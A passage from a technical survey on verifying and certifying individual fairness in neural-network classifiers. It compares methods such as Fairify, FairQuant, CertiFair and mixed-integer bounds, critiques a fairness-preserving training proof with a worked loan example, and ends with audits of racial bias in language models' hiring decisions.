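with $N$ large enough that no ordinary feature changes by more than its tolerance from one point to the next. Each point is then similar to its neighbours. The classifier approves $p_0$ and rejects $p_N$, so there must be a first point $p_k$ that it rejects. It approves $p_{k-1}$, which is similar to $p_k$, so this pair breaks the property. A classifier with no such pair must give everyone the same decision. If the line leaves the input space, a chain that bends around the gaps works just as well, and one always exists in a connected space.

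In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) make a similar point about robustness verifiers, which prove that small changes to an input don't change its classification. If such a verifier has to cover the whole input space at once, only a network that gives everyone the same output can pass.

Attribute-only fairness avoids the problem because each step must leave all ordinary features unchanged, so no chain can link people with different incomes. Discrete inputs also break the chain, but only if neighbouring values are further apart than the tolerance. If people up to five years apart in age count as similar, eight steps still lead from 20 to 60. A verifier can also avoid the problem by reporting what share of the input space is provably fair, or by bounding scores instead of decisions.

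The last option works well on the loan model. Suppose a sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns each score into a probability of approval. Its slope is never more than 1/4. Under Model B, changing $x_1$ alone moves the score by at most 0.04, so it moves the probability by at most 0.01 for every possible applicant. Under Model A, the limit on the change in probability is about 0.2. But Model B's decisions can still flip for 2% of applicants, because a change of 0.01 can move someone close to the cut-off across it.

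### Bounding the largest difference in scores

Benussi and colleagues bound scores in this way for neural networks. Their method looks for the worst pair of similar people anywhere in the input space:

$$\delta_{\max} = \max_{x',\,x''} |f(x') - f(x'')| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_{\text{fair}}(x', x'') \le \epsilon.$$

A proof over all inputs is harder than a local proof because both people being compared are unknown, while a local proof fixes one of them. The method turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which requires replacing every curved function in the network with straight lines.

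For each neuron, bound propagation gives the range of values that can enter it. The method cuts this range into pieces on which the activation function, such as a sigmoid, bends in only one direction. On each piece, the curve lies between a chord joining its ends and a tangent at its midpoint. For a sigmoid between 0 and 1, these lines are less than 0.01 apart. A yes-or-no variable selects the piece. With 32 grid points the error is around $10^{-5}$, and for ReLU neurons it is zero.

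A local proof about decisions can skip the network's final sigmoid, because the sign of the score determines the decision. Here the proof has to include the sigmoid, because the same score difference changes the probability by different amounts at different scores. A difference of 0.04 changes the probability by 0.01 near the cut-off, but by only about 0.004 near a score of 2.

The fair metric also needs a linear form. For a Mahalanobis distance with matrix $S$, the method rotates the features so that they line up with the eigenvectors of $S$. If $z$ denotes the rotated features and $\Lambda_{ii}$ the eigenvalues, similar people must satisfy

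$$|z'_i - z''_i| \le \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\Lambda_{ii}}} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A direction that the metric ignores has an eigenvalue of zero, so movement along it is unlimited. With the learned metric $S = I - P$, every other eigenvalue is 1. The constraints then describe a box whose corners are $\sqrt{k}\,\epsilon$ from its centre, where $k$ is the number of directions with eigenvalue 1. The Adult data have 40 features after preprocessing, so the program may include pairs about six times as far apart as the definition allows. The bound is still valid, but it can be larger than necessary.

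Solving the program exactly can take exponential time, but the solver always has an upper bound on the answer, so stopping it early still gives a valid certificate. Benussi and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds. They certified networks with one to four hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons, trained without the sensitive features. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ the certified bound was already above 0.5 for every network, too weak to rule out very different treatment of similar people. Deeper networks tended to have lower bounds. The method also gave non-trivial bounds for much larger two-layer networks, with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, although the bounds grew with network size, perhaps because the solver ran out of time.

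### Using the program in training

The same program can find, for each person $x_i$ in the training data, the similar person $x_i^*$ whose score differs most. Benussi and colleagues then minimise

$$\lambda\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + (1-\lambda)\,|f(x_i) - f(x_i^*)|,$$

with $\lambda = 1$ for the first half of training and 0.5 for the rest. Unlike SenSR, this uses an optimisation solver for the search instead of following gradients. But it searches only around people in the training data, so the global bound still has to come from a separate calculation after training.

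Solving a program for every person in every round is slow. Networks with 8 to 64 neurons took between 9 minutes and almost 12 hours to train, while SenSR took a few seconds. A network with 100 neurons took nine hours to train on Adult. Its certified bound was 0.0007, compared with 0.042 for the same network trained with SenSR.

The chain argument shows how restrictive a bound of 0.0007 is. If the bound applies at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value used in the other training experiments, changing a numerical feature by one unit on its normalised scale takes five steps and moves the predicted probability by at most 0.0036. The network's probabilities would then hardly depend on any one numerical feature. Part of the improvement may therefore come from compressed scores, the loophole that Shah demonstrated, and measuring accuracy would not reveal this.

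### Two copies of the network

*CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry's method, applies to a network's decisions. It places two copies of the network side by side, feeds one person's data to each copy, and adds a final output that is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. This turns a question about pairs of people into one about a single input to a larger network, which ordinary network verifiers can handle.

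The verifier, PeregriNN, replaces each ReLU with a triangle of linear constraints. If no similar pair can produce an output of 1 even under these looser constraints, the network is fair. Otherwise, PeregriNN refines the approximation until it either proves the network fair or finds a real pair that violates fairness. It is sound and complete, but the search is NP-hard in general.

For training, Khedr and Shoukry want to penalise the largest score difference between similar people. They replace it with an upper bound that is easier to compute:

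$$\max_{x',\,x''\text{ similar}} |f(x') - f(x'')| \;\le\; \max_{\text{all } x',\,x''} |f(x') - f(x'')| \;\le\; B.$$

The first step drops the similarity condition, so $B$ limits the difference between any two people, including a very good and a very bad loan applicant. In the loan model, the middle quantity is 0.60 for Model A, 0.47 for Model B and 0.46 for a lender that ignores $x_1$. Penalising this quantity would reduce $t$, but also the weight on ability to repay.

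The paper proves that a network with $B = 0$ is fair, but such a network gives everybody the same score. The useful certificates therefore come from running the verifier after training, and the penalty has to be small. Its weight was 0.01 or less on three of the four datasets and 0.1 on COMPAS.

### What the 96% measures

Khedr and Shoukry divide the input space into partitions, one for each combination of categorical features, such as occupation and marital status. They define certified global fairness as the percentage of partitions in which the verifier proves that no bad pair exists. The table compares ordinary training with training on the global penalty $B$, both for attribute-only fairness and for a version that also lets numerical features differ slightly.

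| Dataset | Certified, attribute-only (%) | Accuracy (%) | Certified, numerical tolerance (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.8 → 97.9 | 84.6 → 82.3 | 6.4 → 100 | 84.6 → 82.3 |
| German credit | 14.8 → 92.6 | 75.3 → 72.7 | 8.6 → 95.1 | 75.3 → 73.0 |
| COMPAS | 47.2 → 100 | 68.3 → 65.1 | 11.1 → 100 | 68.3 → 65.1 |
| Law School | 34.2 → 70.1 | 87.6 → 84.9 | 6.9 → 51.9 | 87.6 → 79.9 |

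The "96%" improvement in the abstract matches the first result for Adult, a gain of 96 percentage points in the share of partitions, not people, that pass. One bad pair fails a whole partition, and a combination of categories that nobody has counts as much as a common one. Because the loan model has no categorical features, it has only one partition, and A and B would both score 0%. The Adult result also concerns attribute-only fairness, so deleting the sensitive attribute would have raised the share to 100%.

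Numerical tolerance is the more demanding test. A chain of small steps can cross each partition, so if the tolerance applies to every numerical feature and these features vary continuously, a network can pass in a partition only by giving everyone in it the same decision. The Adult network that scored 100% would then have to decide by categories alone, ignoring age, working hours and every other number. It was still 82.3% accurate, so categories are evidently enough for most predictions on this dataset. A lender that had to ignore income and debt would probably lose far more accuracy.

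In the German credit experiments, raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the certified share from 95.1% to 100% but cut accuracy from 73.0% to 66.3%, which is lower than the accuracy from classifying everyone as a good risk.

Khedr and Shoukry also show that local proofs can mislead about a whole network. One Adult network had local certificates for 100% of the people checked, but the verifier could certify only 66% of its partitions. The pairs that violated fairness were far from the training data, so they matter only if people like them will apply.

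### Dividing the input space

Verifiers for already trained networks have mostly checked attribute-only fairness, which a useful classifier can satisfy. In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) tested 25 networks from earlier research and from Kaggle, a website where programmers share models. The networks predicted income (the Adult dataset), credit risk (German credit) or whether a customer would accept a bank's offer (Bank).

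Fairify cuts the range of each feature into pieces of limited size and combines them into boxes, which gave 510 boxes for Bank, 201 for German credit and 16,000 for Adult. Within a small box, many neurons output zero for every input, and Fairify removes those it can prove inactive. It then gives two copies of the smaller network to Z3, a general solver for logical formulas. Without this pruning, the solver reached a result for only one of the 25 networks in 30 hours.

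If the solver runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that merely seem inactive in simulations. Any resulting proof applies only to the pruned network, so Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying that version.

With 30 minutes per network, Fairify proved 19 of the 25 unfair, proved none fair, and left six undecided. One bad pair in any box proves a network unfair, but proving it fair requires verifying every box. On Adult, Fairify never got through more than 5% of the boxes, so it could not have proved any of those networks fair even if they were. With an hour per network and smaller boxes, it found bad pairs in three of the six undecided networks.

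Some of the bad pairs consist of unlikely people, such as two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. Such a pair disproves global fairness, but it gives little information about how often the network treats real people unfairly.

FairQuant, a verifier by Kim and colleagues, measures how much of the input space is fair. For each box of inputs, it computes an interval of scores for the same people under each value of the sensitive attribute. If both intervals are on the same side of the cut-off, everyone in the box gets the same decision under either value. If they are on opposite sides, changing the value flips everyone's decision. If either interval crosses the cut-off, FairQuant halves the box along the feature that most influences the output and checks each half.

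Comparing the two extremes of $x_1$ in the loan model and halving the undecided ranges of $x_2$ up to seven times gives these results:

| Model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.4% | 39.1% | 1.6% |
| B | 96.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Further halving would bring the proved shares closer to the true 60% and 40% for A, and 98% and 2% for B. FairQuant therefore distinguishes the two models, unlike a yes-or-no verdict or a count of categorical partitions.

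On real networks, FairQuant halves a box up to 20 times. After 15 halvings it also tries a few random pairs of inputs, and if one violates fairness, it stops and leaves the box undecided. Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on the 25 Fairify networks and seven new ones trained on COMPAS data, the largest with 10,000 neurons.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Networks | Space proved fair | Longest run |
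|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Age | 8 | 84–96% | 71 seconds |
| German credit | Age | 5 | 33–99.8% | 32 seconds |
| Adult | Gender | 12 | 19–91% | 8 minutes |
| COMPAS | Race | 7 | 97–98% | 101 seconds |

FairQuant found bad pairs in all 32 networks, including the six that Fairify had left undecided. Fairify's main results, however, concern race on Adult and sex on German credit. All the networks receive the sensitive attribute as an input, and ordinary training does nothing to make them ignore it completely.

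The percentages are shares of the input space, with every combination of features treated as equally likely. The German credit inputs allow more than 435 trillion possible individuals, while the dataset has 1,000 people, so a network could be fair on 99% of the space and still be unfair to many real applicants. Kim and colleagues say the method could easily use a realistic population instead. A high percentage can also reflect an uninformative model. The two German credit networks with more than 99% certified were only 69% and 71% accurate, about as good as calling everyone a good risk.

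Newer methods have not removed the conflict between tolerance and useful decisions. Zhang and Sun's 2025 training method targets attribute-only fairness, and Ma and colleagues' 2026 repair method gives only local proofs.

### Bounding the average over nearby populations

Wicker and colleagues avoid unrealistic applicants by certifying an average over populations close to the observed one. Let $g(x)$ be the largest difference in output between person $x$ and anyone similar. The property they certify is

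$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_n)\le\gamma} \mathbb{E}_P[g(X)] \le \tau,$$

where $P_n$ is the sample and $\tau$ the tolerance. Here $W$ measures how far people move with an ordinary distance, not the fair metric. The fair metric determines who is similar to whom, and $\gamma$ limits how far the population can shift.

For a single person, the method propagates the enclosing box from the previous section, which gets looser very quickly as the number of features grows.

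The metric also seems to contain an error. The paper writes the squared distance as $(x-x')^\top S^{-1}(x-x')$, so the box should have unlimited length along any feature the metric ignores. The appendix instead sets $S = I - P$, which makes that length zero. In the loan model, the box would hold $x_1$ fixed, so the certificate would not cover discrimination by $x_1$. The theorem about the box is correct, but if the experiments used this formula, their certificates may leave out the differences that matter most.

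To cover nearby populations, the method enlarges each person's box instead of moving the person. If person $i$ moves a distance $\varphi_i$, their new position and everyone similar to it stay inside a box enlarged by $\varphi_i$. Let $w_i(\varphi_i)$ be the width of the output interval for that box. The bound is then

$$\max_{\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n \ge 0}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(\varphi_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi_i^{\,p} \le \gamma^p,$$

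where $p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance. This reduces the problem to dividing a budget among $n$ people.

The enlarged boxes make the bound looser. Suppose similar applicants in the loan model differ only in $x_1$, and the population may shift by 0.01 on average. Under Model B, the average difference in any such population is at most 0.01, but the method's bound is about 0.019. The enlarged boxes also contain applicants with different $x_2$, so the method counts some legitimate differences as unfairness.

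Even the exact average difference in probability is a poor guide to how many decisions $x_1$ can flip. Moving applicants by 0.01 on average can bring 22% of them close enough to Model B's cut-off that changing $x_1$ flips the decision, up from 2%, while the average difference stays below 0.01.

### Two gaps in the population certificate

The result is a certificate only if the optimiser finds the best division of the budget. Wicker and colleagues argue that it will, because each $w_i$ increases with $\varphi_i$ and such functions are quasi-convex. But a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. If one person's width rises immediately and another's rises steeply only after a large move, a gradient-based method may allocate the budget to the wrong person.

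In the paper's own check, the optimiser ended below the maximum found by a numerical search in 6 of 15 cases, by up to 0.033, when typical values were around 0.3. The paper treats these errors as tolerable, but a number below the true maximum isn't an upper bound. Chu's approach of drawing a concave curve above the individual curves would avoid searching for the maximum and give a valid, though looser, bound.

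The other gap concerns the sample. The ball of populations surrounds the people in the data, not the real population, so the method has to assume that they are independent draws from it. Wicker and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to conclude that the result has an error of at most $\eta$ with probability $1-\alpha$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2\eta^2}.$$

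At 95% confidence, the 1,000 people in their experiments give an error of 0.043. An error of 0.01 would take about 18,400 people.

This is straightforward when $\gamma = 0$ and the bound is a plain average. When $\gamma > 0$, the optimiser uses the sample to divide the budget, so the terms are not independent. The result still varies little between samples, but it can be systematically lower than the worst case for the real population. SenSR's theorem deals with this by bounding the error for all penalty weights at once, which is one reason its bound is so much weaker.

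### Population certificates as a training penalty

Wicker and colleagues also add these quantities to the training loss. They trained networks with two layers of 256 neurons on US census data to predict income, employment and health insurance coverage. Each table entry gives accuracy, then the certified bound for $\gamma = 0.1$.

| Training | Income | Employment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute removed | 82.0% / 1.000 | 80.9% / 0.999 | 72.1% / 1.000 |
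| Penalty on people in the data | 77.1% / 0.130 | 74.3% / 0.178 | 69.9% / 0.288 |
| Penalty on a lower estimate for nearby populations | 76.3% / 0.095 | 73.8% / 0.091 | 69.8% / 0.136 |
| Penalty on the upper bound for nearby populations | 72.5% / 0.042 | 72.4% / 0.067 | 68.1% / 0.071 |

Without a penalty on the upper bound, the bound is essentially 1, the largest possible difference, so the certificate guarantees nothing. The penalty lowers the bound to 0.042 for income, but accuracy falls by almost ten points. A sampling error of 0.043 would double that bound.

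The method makes training much faster. A network with 4,096 neurons took less than an hour to train on a laptop using the lower estimate, and about five minutes using the penalty on people in the data. Benussi and colleagues had trained networks with up to 100 neurons, so network size increased about 40 times, less than the two orders of magnitude the paper claims. They had already certified networks of 4,096 neurons, however, so the gain is mainly in training. The new bounds also get looser as networks grow, and they apply to an average instead of the worst pair.

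To test the bounds on real population shifts, Wicker and colleagues trained networks on data from California and applied them to other states. They set $\gamma$ from the measured distances between states, which ranged up to about 0.4 for the insurance data. The upper bounds stayed above the unfairness estimates for the other states, and were reasonably close to them for networks trained with the population penalties. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose $\gamma$ using data from the other states. A lender entering a new market would have to guess $\gamma$, and the certificate does not cover a population that shifts further than the guess.

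## Training meant to keep a network fair at every update

Verifying a network after training is slow and often fails to produce a certificate. Biswas and Rajan checked 25 ordinary networks with Fairify, and none was provably fair. To avoid this problem, Zhang and Sun start from a network that Fairify has already proved fair and train it with updates meant to preserve fairness, so that the finished network needs no verification. They aim for attribute-only fairness over all possible inputs.

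The trained networks did well in tests, but the proof has a gap because it controls only the average effect of an update. Attribute-only fairness requires every update to have exactly zero effect.

### The three lemmas

By Lemma 3.1, every network structure has some choice of weights that makes it fair. Setting all the weights to zero is enough, because everybody then gets the same output. A network with all-zero weights hardly learns, so Zhang and Sun suggest tiny random weights instead, such as $\pm e^{-10}$ (about ±0.000045), and use Fairify to check that the result is fair.

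By Lemma 3.2, if none of the neurons that feed the output depends on the sensitive attribute, the output doesn't either, because the network computes it from those neurons alone. The converse is false. For example, the neurons $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$ both depend on the sensitive attribute $x_1$, but the score $u - v - 1 = 2x_2 - 1$ does not.

Lemma 3.3 covers updates. Write $z(x, s)$ for the output for someone with ordinary features $x$ and sensitive attribute $s$. If the network is fair before an update, the lemma says it stays fair as long as each parameter $\theta_k$ meets at least one of two conditions for every $x$:

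$$\sum_{s} \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_k}(x, s) = 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_k}(x, s_1) = \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_k}(x, s_2) \ \text{ for all } s_1, s_2.$$

Suppose $x_1$ in the loan model takes only the values −1 and 1, and training starts at $t = 0$. The derivative of the score with respect to $t$ is $x_1$, so the derivatives for the two attribute values cancel and $t$ meets the first condition. The derivative with respect to the weight on $x_2$ is $x_2$ for both attribute values, so that weight meets the second condition.

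### Randomising the attribute during training

The first condition sums gradients over every value of the attribute, but each person in the training data has only one value. If applicants with $x_1 = 1$ repay more often in the data, ordinary training will learn this pattern and increase $t$.

Zhang and Sun break this link with randomised response, a technique from survey research in which people answer a sensitive question truthfully only some of the time. For an attribute with $m$ possible values, their method keeps a person's real value with probability

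$$p = \frac{e^\gamma}{e^\gamma + m - 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. With two values, $\gamma = 0$ makes the attribute a coin toss. At $\gamma = 1$ the method keeps the real value 73% of the time, so the network can still learn part of the original pattern.

Algorithm 1 then works as follows:

1. Compute $p$ from the chosen $\gamma$.
2. Draw a new attribute value for each person in the training data.
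3. Compute the gradient of the loss from the drawn attribute, the person's real ordinary features and their real label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh draws, and average all the gradients.
5. Adjust the weights by the learning rate times this average, and return to step 2.

The algorithm does not specify how many times to repeat the draws. In practice, training uses small batches instead of the whole dataset.

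To choose $\gamma$, Zhang and Sun look for a value that makes the expected gradient zero wherever the attribute's influence has to stop. In the loan model, the expected derivative with respect to $t$ for someone whose real attribute is 1 is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1,$$

which is zero only at $p = 1/2$, or $\gamma = 0$. A solution doesn't always exist. If the lender codes the attribute as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1, the expected derivative is the probability of drawing a 1, which is positive for every $\gamma$.

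Theorem 3.4 states that if a network is fair and these expected gradients are zero, the network after one update "is expected to be individually fair". Proposition 3.5 states, without the qualification "expected", that training a fair network with Algorithm 1 is guaranteed to give a fair network. Zhang and Sun likewise write in their online summary that the model "was never allowed to become unfair".

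### What one update does to the loan model

The loan model is a counterexample to the proposition. At $t = 0$ it is fair, since the lender approves everyone with $x_2 \ge 0.5$. Let $\gamma = 0$, and assume that each person's gradient has size 1, the most the logistic loss allows. Each person then pushes $t$ up or down by the same amount, depending on a coin toss. The average of 64 such pushes has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. With the paper's batch size of 64 and learning rate of 0.01, one update leaves $t$ with a standard deviation of

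$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} = 0.00125.$$

The flip rate in this model equals the size of $t$, so a weight of 0.00125 makes the decision depend on $x_1$ for 0.125% of applicants. A single update leaves the weight at exactly zero only if the 64 pushes split evenly, which happens about 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, the update makes a fair model unfair.

Averaging over repeated draws shrinks the effect.

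| Draws per person | Standard deviation of $t$ | Flip rate at that weight | Chance that $t$ is exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.125% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.000125 | 0.0125% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0000125 | 0.00125% | 0.1% |

The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of draws and never reaches zero. Exact fairness becomes less likely with more draws, because more coin tosses are less likely to split exactly in half.

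It would be better to train on each person twice, once with each attribute value. The two pushes on $t$ then cancel exactly, so $t$ stays at 0 throughout training. But the lender ends up with the same model it would get by leaving out $x_1$.

Over many updates the errors accumulate, though not without limit. A random attribute is useless for prediction, so training pulls $t$ back towards zero. For a well-calibrated logistic model, a standard approximation gives a long-run standard deviation of

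$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{2 \times 64}} \approx 0.009.$$

If the weight on $x_2$ is still 2, that gives a flip rate of about 0.9%, a little under half of Model B's. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training would reduce the flip rate further, but again not to zero.

### Other gaps in the argument

Zhang and Sun recognise that actual updates deviate from the expected one, and they use Chebyshev's inequality to limit how often large deviations occur:

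$$P(\text{change} > \tau) \le \frac{\sigma^2/\delta}{\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single training example, $\delta$ is the number of examples sampled and $\tau$ is a threshold. In the loan model, the probability that one update moves $t$ by more than 0.005 is at most 6.25%. A larger sample lowers this limit, but $\tau$ has to be greater than zero, and attribute-only fairness allows no change at all. The inequality could support an approximate guarantee, such as a small flip rate with high probability. That would require a further argument about how errors add up over thousands of updates and how many decisions they affect.

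The proof of Lemma 3.3 also uses a linear approximation, which ignores terms that depend on the square of the update. For example, a neuron might output $\theta^2 s + \theta$, where $s$ is −1 or 1. At $\theta = 0$ everyone gets an output of 0, and the derivative is 1 for both values of $s$, so the second condition holds. If an update moves $\theta$ to 0.01, the outputs become 0.0101 and 0.0099, and the neuron is no longer fair. This neuron is artificial, but the paper's definition of a network includes it. The problem doesn't arise in the loan model, whose score is linear in its weights.

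Taken literally, the condition in Theorem 3.4 covers every parameter of the neurons concerned, including the constant each neuron adds to its sum. The loan model can't meet that condition, because the derivative of its score with respect to the constant is always 1. The theorem makes sense only if the condition is limited to the weights that carry the attribute.

Fairify also checks a weaker condition than the lemma needs. Lemma 3.3 assumes that the starting network gives identical outputs for all values of the attribute, but Biswas and Rajan designed Fairify to compare only the signs of the outputs, which determine the decisions. Suppose a lender starts with the score $0.1x_1 - 1$. Under this score the lender rejects everyone, so Fairify would prove it fair. If training then raises the weight on $x_2$ from 0 to 2 and leaves $t$ untouched, the score becomes $0.1x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$, and changing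 $x_1$ flips the decision for 10% of applicants. The finished model is unfair even though no update favoured either value of the attribute.

The same problem is much smaller with starting weights of 0.000045. If $t$ stayed at that value, the loan model would flip about one decision in 22,000. But in a deep network, later layers can amplify a small early dependence as their weights grow.

A developer could close these gaps by keeping only the attribute's weights at zero throughout training. The other weights could start at their usual random values, so the network would learn normally, and no verifier would be needed. This is the same as omitting the attribute, which already gives an exact global guarantee.

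### What the verified starting networks can do

Fairify proved all six of Zhang and Sun's starting networks fair, taking between 2 and 38 minutes for each. The network for Census, their name for the Adult data, took the longest, and Fairify had to check 16,000 boxes of inputs for it. On an ordinary trained network with 84.85% accuracy, Fairify checked only 21 of those boxes in 178 minutes. It found pairs of inputs that violated fairness in 15 of them and left the other 6 undecided.

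Zhang and Sun suggest that untrained networks are easier to verify. The likely reason is that these networks give everyone the same answer. On four of the datasets, their accuracy equals the share of the majority class in the test sets that Ruoss and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the starting network | Share of the majority class |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| COMPAS | 55.6% | 55.6% |
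| Health | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Law School | 73.7% | 73.7% |

The recipe with weights of ±0.000045 would produce this behaviour. Signals from the inputs shrink at every layer until the constant in the last layer outweighs them and determines the sign of the output. Fairify can then easily prove that no decision depends on the attribute, because the decision is the same for every input. We therefore learn little from this verification about the useful network that training produces.

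### The comparison with other methods

Zhang and Sun compared their method with ordinary training and three earlier methods: LCIFR, the mixed-integer method of Benussi and colleagues (labelled MILP in the paper), and the population method of Wicker and colleagues (labelled U-DIF). They used six datasets, ranging from 1,000 people in the German credit data to about 218,000 in Health, and kept 20% of each for testing. Their own networks had five hidden layers with 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons.

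For each person in the test set, the researchers changed the sensitive attribute and checked whether the decision changed. The table gives consistency, the share of people whose decision stayed the same, followed by accuracy, both in per cent. The new method reached 100% consistency on all the other attributes tested in the Census and German credit datasets.

| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary | LCIFR | MILP | U-DIF | Zhang and Sun |
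|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 96.36 / 83.30 | 100 / 83.10 | 94.68 / 83.10 | 99.72 / 83.17 | 100 / 83.23 |
| Bank, age | 84.19 / 89.00 | 99.94 / 88.50 | 96.93 / 88.04 | 100 / 87.93 | 100 / 88.51 |
| German credit, gender | 87.00 / 75.50 | 100 / 75.00 | 90.00 / 75.00 | 100 / 70.49 | 100 / 75.00 |
| COMPAS, race | 90.11 / 72.53 | 100 / 66.37 | 95.71 / 55.95 | 100 / 55.37 | 100 / 67.75 |
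| Health, gender | 64.10 / 80.70 | 99.10 / 80.90 | 96.61 / 70.07 | 100 / 68.93 | 100 / 80.70 |
| Law School, gender | 25.60 / 84.41 | 51.10 / 84.40 | 98.62 / 75.74 | 90.36 / 83.96 | 100 / 84.40 |

The perfect consistency is evidence that these networks hardly use the attribute. With no flips among the 6,512 people in the Census test set, the true flip rate is below about 0.05% at 95% confidence. That is much lower than the 0.9% in the loan model, perhaps because fewer real people are close to the cut-off. The German credit test set has only 200 people, so the upper bound there is 1.5%.

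These tests can't establish fairness for every possible input. Zhang and Sun used Fairify before training but report no verification afterwards, since their proposition is supposed to make it unnecessary. Running a verifier on the trained networks would have tested that proposition most directly, and it was probably feasible, because FairQuant took at most eight minutes on networks of similar size trained on the Adult dataset.

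The Law School result, which appears to be the biggest improvement, is doubtful. The figures for ordinary training and LCIFR are the same as the certified shares from Ruoss and colleagues, which cover changes in both race and gender and can understate how many people a network treats consistently. The 64.10% for ordinary training on Health also matches a certified share. Zhang and Sun nevertheless count 2,191 law students as treated unfairly under LCIFR. It is also hard to believe that an ordinary network changes its prediction for three quarters of students when their gender changes but still predicts bar exam results with 84% accuracy, as their figures imply if taken at face value.

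MILP and U-DIF are also weak baselines on COMPAS, where they were only about as accurate as giving everybody the same answer. High consistency is easy to achieve at that level of accuracy.

The new method was on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training. Most of the drop came from COMPAS, where accuracy fell from 72.53% to 67.75%. On Census, the new method misclassified 98 people whom other methods classified correctly, and all 98 earned more than $50,000.

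The comparison lacks the most informative baseline, an ordinary network trained without the sensitive attribute, so there is no evidence that randomising the attribute is better than deleting it. The baseline network would score 100% on the consistency test because it never sees the attribute. It would also show whether the lower accuracy on COMPAS comes from losing the information about race or from the training method.

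Zhang and Sun's training took about 122 seconds for a hundred passes through the Census data, only 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. The small increase over ordinary training suggests that they used a single draw per person, since every extra draw requires another gradient calculation. Their comparison leaves out the 38 minutes that Fairify needed to verify the starting network, which is almost 19 times as long as the training.

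The method scales well because no verifier runs during training. Zhang and Sun trained a network with about 8.4 million parameters to 84.93% accuracy on Census. They also varied the depth from one to nine hidden layers, and the networks remained consistent in tests.

The consistency test measures attribute-only fairness, which MILP and U-DIF were not designed to certify. MILP limits differences in scores under a learned metric. When Benussi and colleagues measured those differences, networks trained without the sensitive attribute did worst. For networks with more than one hidden layer, MILP improved on them by an average factor of about 79,000. Zhang and Sun's method would probably do no better by this measure than deleting the attribute, because randomising an attribute does not change its proxies.

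## Testing individual fairness on a finite sample

The consistency test that Zhang and Sun ran on their networks resembles a correspondence study, in which economists send employers matched applications under different names. Statistical tests of individual fairness extend this design to other kinds of similarity and control how often the auditor wrongly judges a fair model to be unfair.

### From employers to models

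Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known correspondence study in 2004, after answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report that in that study applications with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later study of 108 large companies, with about 83,000 applications, found a gap of 1.6 points.

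An audit of software can be more exact because a model can judge the same CV under two names separately, while an employer who received both versions would become suspicious. The auditor can then see whether the name changed each decision. Gao and colleagues did this with 14 language models, asking each for a yes-or-no callback decision on 24,024 pairs of identical profiles. The table shows four of the models.

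| Language model | Callback gap, White minus Black (points) | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% |

An audit of individual fairness has to count the decisions that change in each direction, because opposite changes cancel in the gap between White and Black callback rates. That gap is too small to distinguish from zero for GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-5.4-mini called back only the White applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black applicant in 904, so the name changed 1,775 decisions that nearly cancel in the gap. Gemma-4-31B has a statistically significant gap, but the name changed far fewer of its decisions.

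Under attribute-only fairness, all these flips are violations, because a name shouldn't matter for any reason. But they aren't necessarily evidence of racial discrimination. Gao and colleagues did not compare two names from the same group as a control, so some of the models may be reacting erratically to any change in the text. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) includes a control of this kind in its audit of five language models.

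A name is also only one possible signal of race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Even the direction of the measured bias could depend on the cue. Averages can also hide differences between jobs. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) scored 80 versions of each CV under different Indian names and found no overall effect, but possible effects for particular combinations of model and job.

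### The Fair Transport Hypothesis test

In *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, Xue, Yurochkin and Sun turn the correspondence study into a general test, which they call the Fair Transport Hypothesis (FaiTH) test. The auditor uses an optimisation program to replace people in the sample with similar people, instead of changing names by hand, and measures how much the model's average loss can rise.

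The test assumes that there are only $K$ possible kinds of people, each with particular features and a true label. Let $f_i$ be the share of people of kind $i$, $\ell_i$ the model's loss on them, and $c_{ij}$ the squared fair distance from kind $i$ to kind $j$. The program chooses the share $\Pi_{ij}$ of people to move from $i$ to $j$:

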